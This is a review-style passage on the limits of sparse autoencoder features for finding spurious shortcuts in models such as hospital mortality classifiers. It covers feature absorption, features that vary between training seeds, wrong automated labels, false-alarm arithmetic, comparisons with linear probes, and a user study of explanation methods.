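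Training for sparsity causes absorption. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular unit directions p and c, and c never occurs without p, just as "short" never occurs without an initial S. An input with both concepts has the activation p + c. Two separate features would rebuild it with a strength of 1 each, for an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single feature with the direction (p + c)/√2 rebuilds it just as well with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Under the TopK rule, the merged feature takes up one of the k places instead of two. Training therefore favors the merged feature, and the feature for p is inactive whenever c is present.

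Hospital records probably contain many such hierarchies. If a heart clinic uses its own version of hospital A's template, the feature for hospital A may be inactive on the clinic's notes. Ablating it wouldn't change the model's output on those notes, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model ignores the hospital when processing them.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably misses some cases because it counts only those where a single other feature takes over. Smith and colleagues write that the newer Matryoshka dictionaries have made substantial progress on the problem.

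### Cues spread over several features

Some concepts have no single feature. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that recognizing whether a historical figure was a politician required all eight features they had selected. Smith and colleagues needed at least five features to detect harmful requests almost as well as an ordinary probe, and those features still did worse than the probe on new kinds of requests.

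*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) studied individual neurons in image models instead of dictionary features. It found that the models only partly separate spurious features from others, and that the degree of separation depends on the type of network. This incomplete separation may be one reason ablating race features had so little effect on decisions about patients.

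### Different seeds and training data

Retraining a dictionary with a different random seed can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the features of two dictionaries. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries for the older language model GPT-2 and required only the decoder directions to be similar. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training text instead and compared the resulting dictionaries with one trained on 500 million tokens.

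| Study | Language model | What differed | Features that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Seed | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | Seed | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Seed | 75% on average |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 5 million tokens instead of 500 million | 2% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 50 million tokens instead of 500 million | 29% |

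The percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies used different matching rules and dictionary sizes. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger dictionaries. Many of the features that appeared in only one dictionary had clear meanings, so an auditor with a single dictionary would miss some understandable features. If a shortcut's feature has a 30% chance of appearing in any one dictionary, training three raises the chance of finding it to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, but also triples the number of features to inspect.

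Good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary has found reproducible features. Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on far less text reconstructed nearly as well as the full dictionary, but the features still differed greatly. O'Neill and colleagues trained their medical dictionaries on 49 million tokens of text, so a dictionary trained on more text might well contain different features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial data with known true features, and their dictionaries recovered only 9% of them.

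Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, with unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features responded more often to fragments of words, capitalization and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features. This is the most important finding for template shortcuts, because line breaks and list marks in hospital notes are cues of the same kind.

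Removing many unstable features barely affected how well GPT-2 predicted the next word, but a line break could matter little for that task and still matter a great deal to a classifier that predicts deaths. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every dictionary, so an auditor could test the whole region even if its individual features change from run to run. An auditor who kept only reproducible features could lose the formatting cues.

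### Wrong names and false alarms

Automated labels can be wrong even for features that detect a concept well. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Other labels are too broad. A feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French.

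Paulo and Belrose measured label quality by having a language model use each label to predict which texts activate the feature. Half of the texts activated it, so guessing would score about 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. Repeating the labeling, as in the hospital mortality audit, removes labels that vary between runs but not mistakes that every run shares.

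Labels from general text cause further problems in a clinic. For example, a feature labeled "vehicle maintenance" was active on heart valve replacements. O'Neill and colleagues list features from a general-purpose dictionary that are active on medical text. Several respond to ordinary words such as "often" and "get". One responds to "block" and "obstruction", both when an electrical signal fails to pass through the heart and when an air bubble obstructs a heart chamber. A cardiologist would treat these as different problems, but the feature's label does not distinguish them.

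A feature with a correct label can also lead to a false alarm if the model ignores the cue it detects. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a feature for strings of numbers could identify headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUROC of 0.782. This suggests an odd pattern in the headlines, but a classifier trained on them might not use it.

### How many flags a reviewer would have to check

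Even a fairly accurate judge raises many false alarms when few features are spurious. Suppose a dictionary has 8,000 features, of which 20 represent shortcuts that the model relies on. The judge, whether a person or a language model, flags 90% of these 20 and 2% of the other 7,980. The reviewer then receives 18 true flags and about 160 false ones, so only one flag in ten is right. In general,

share of flags that are right = s × n / (s × n + f × (N − n))

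where N is the number of features, n the number of spurious ones, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.23%.

Ranking the features by their effect on the output before anyone labels them reduces the work, and takes little compute with the slope calculation described earlier. For example, if the top 400 features include 16 of the 20 spurious ones and the judge looks only at those 400, the judge will miss the other four.

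| Features the judge sees | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 8,000 | 2% | 18 | 160 | One in ten |
| Top 400 by effect | 2% | 14 | 8 | About two thirds |
| Top 400 by effect | 10% | 14 | 38 | About a quarter |

The 10% rate may be more realistic for the top 400, because the features with the largest effects include most of the real medical evidence, and a judge could mistake some of it for an artifact. Ranking can't correct these mistakes, because real evidence also changes the output. It removes false alarms only for cues that don't affect the output.

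Ranking also drops four of the spurious features before anyone sees them. If a cue is spread over ten features, all ten might rank below the top 400. The ranking also depends on which notes are included in the average. A feature that adds 1 to the log odds of death in 1% of notes has an average effect of only 0.01 over all notes, although it changes the prediction a lot for those patients. Averaging only over the notes in which a feature is active would rank it higher.

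The example counts only shortcuts that have a feature in the dictionary. If the model relied on ten more that had no feature in it, the audit would find 14 of the 30.

### Dictionary features against ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues tested dictionary features on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They compared probes trained on dictionary features with five standard methods trained directly on the activations. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on test data. Adding dictionary probes to the methods they could choose from slightly lowered average performance. It also didn't help when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. In separate comparisons, dictionary probes did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the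 test data differed from the training data.

An apparent advantage for dictionaries depended on a weak comparison. Dictionary probes that combined each feature's strength across all the words of a text beat ordinary probes that used only the last word on 19.6% of tasks. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, this fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as part of a pattern in which promising results for dictionaries disappeared whenever the researchers found a strong simpler method.

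Smith and colleagues got a similar result for detecting harmful requests. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999, even on new kinds of requests, and dictionary probes scored lower. Because of this and other negative results, the DeepMind team deprioritized research on sparse autoencoders.

Both teams nevertheless found spurious cues in their data by inspecting dictionary features. The DeepMind team found that a feature for question marks was among the best at separating harmless from harmful requests, because only the harmless set contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a punctuation feature separated human texts from ChatGPT texts with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts in their dataset more often ended with a period.

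Kantamneni and colleagues then showed that logistic regression could have revealed the same cue. They applied their trained classifier to 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. But they already knew what to look for, so this doesn't show that they would have noticed the cue without the dictionary. A fair comparison would give each tool to a different group of people who knew nothing about the cue. Kantamneni and colleagues also mention that dictionaries may have an advantage because they can separate several cues that a classifier combines into a single direction.

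### Discovering unknown cues or acting on known ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these negative results concern the wrong kind of task. In probing and steering, the researcher names a concept in advance, and simpler methods can then detect or change it. Dictionaries are more useful when the researcher wants a list of concepts nobody has named. They list finding spurious correlations in healthcare models as one possible use.

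Their strongest evidence is an earlier study led by Movva, which looked for concepts that predict outcomes such as how much attention a news headline gets. Hypotheses from a dictionary were statistically significant more often than those from topic models or a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. The task resembles searching a dataset for shortcuts, but it does not test whether a trained model relies on the concepts.

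Peng and colleagues also argue that unreliable features do less harm in discovery. Once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and no longer need the feature. This protects an audit against false alarms but not against missed shortcuts, because nobody checks a concept that no feature suggested.

Marks, who led the work on SHIFT, takes nearly the opposite view in a reply to the DeepMind report. He is not sure that interpretability helps discover spurious correlations. SHIFT impressed him because it could remove a known one without labeled examples that separate gender from profession. He estimates only about 35% of the value of interpretability comes from finding unexpected problems. He also argues that the probing experiments are a poor test of dictionaries, since even a perfect dictionary might not lead to better probes.

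The disagreement depends partly on how often developers lack data that separate a cue from the label. One commenter doubted that developers would lack such data if they made a serious effort to collect them. Medicine may be one of the harder cases, since patients for whom the cue and the label don't match can be rare. Marks acknowledges that the success of simply deleting gendered words makes him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder problems.

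The two positions also require different tests. To support Peng and colleagues, experimenters would need to measure how many unsuspected shortcuts people find with and without a dictionary. To support Marks, they would need a known shortcut that no simple edit can remove.

### Whether explanations help people notice a shortcut

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of older kinds of explanations on 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers asked them whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some of the classifiers relied on a planted cue. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other.

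Participants saw no explanation, a saliency map, the training images that most influenced the prediction, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much the output depends on concepts a user has named. The table shows the median rating, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Planted cue, no warning | Planted cue, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
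| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, the explanations made people less enthusiastic about the faulty model, but the median participant didn't reject it. The median participant rejected it only in the group that had both a warning and TCAV scores. Among people with TCAV scores, the warning also lowered the rating of the normal model from 4 to 3, so the rejection may be partly due to greater suspicion in general.

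In tests without human participants, saliency maps often highlighted a hospital tag on X-rays even when the model did not use it. Neither saliency maps nor TCAV reliably detected a blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it specifically. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanation methods when the cue is unknown, and concludes that some may be effective after all.

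A TCAV user has to name the concept to test, but a dictionary could supply it. A reviewer who reads "text burned into the top border" in a list of features is in effect warned about that specific cue. Whether this works depends on how accurate the label is and how many other features are on the list. The DeepMind and Kantamneni teams noticed unsuspected cues this way, but they were interpretability experts, and neither team had a comparison group search the same data without a dictionary.
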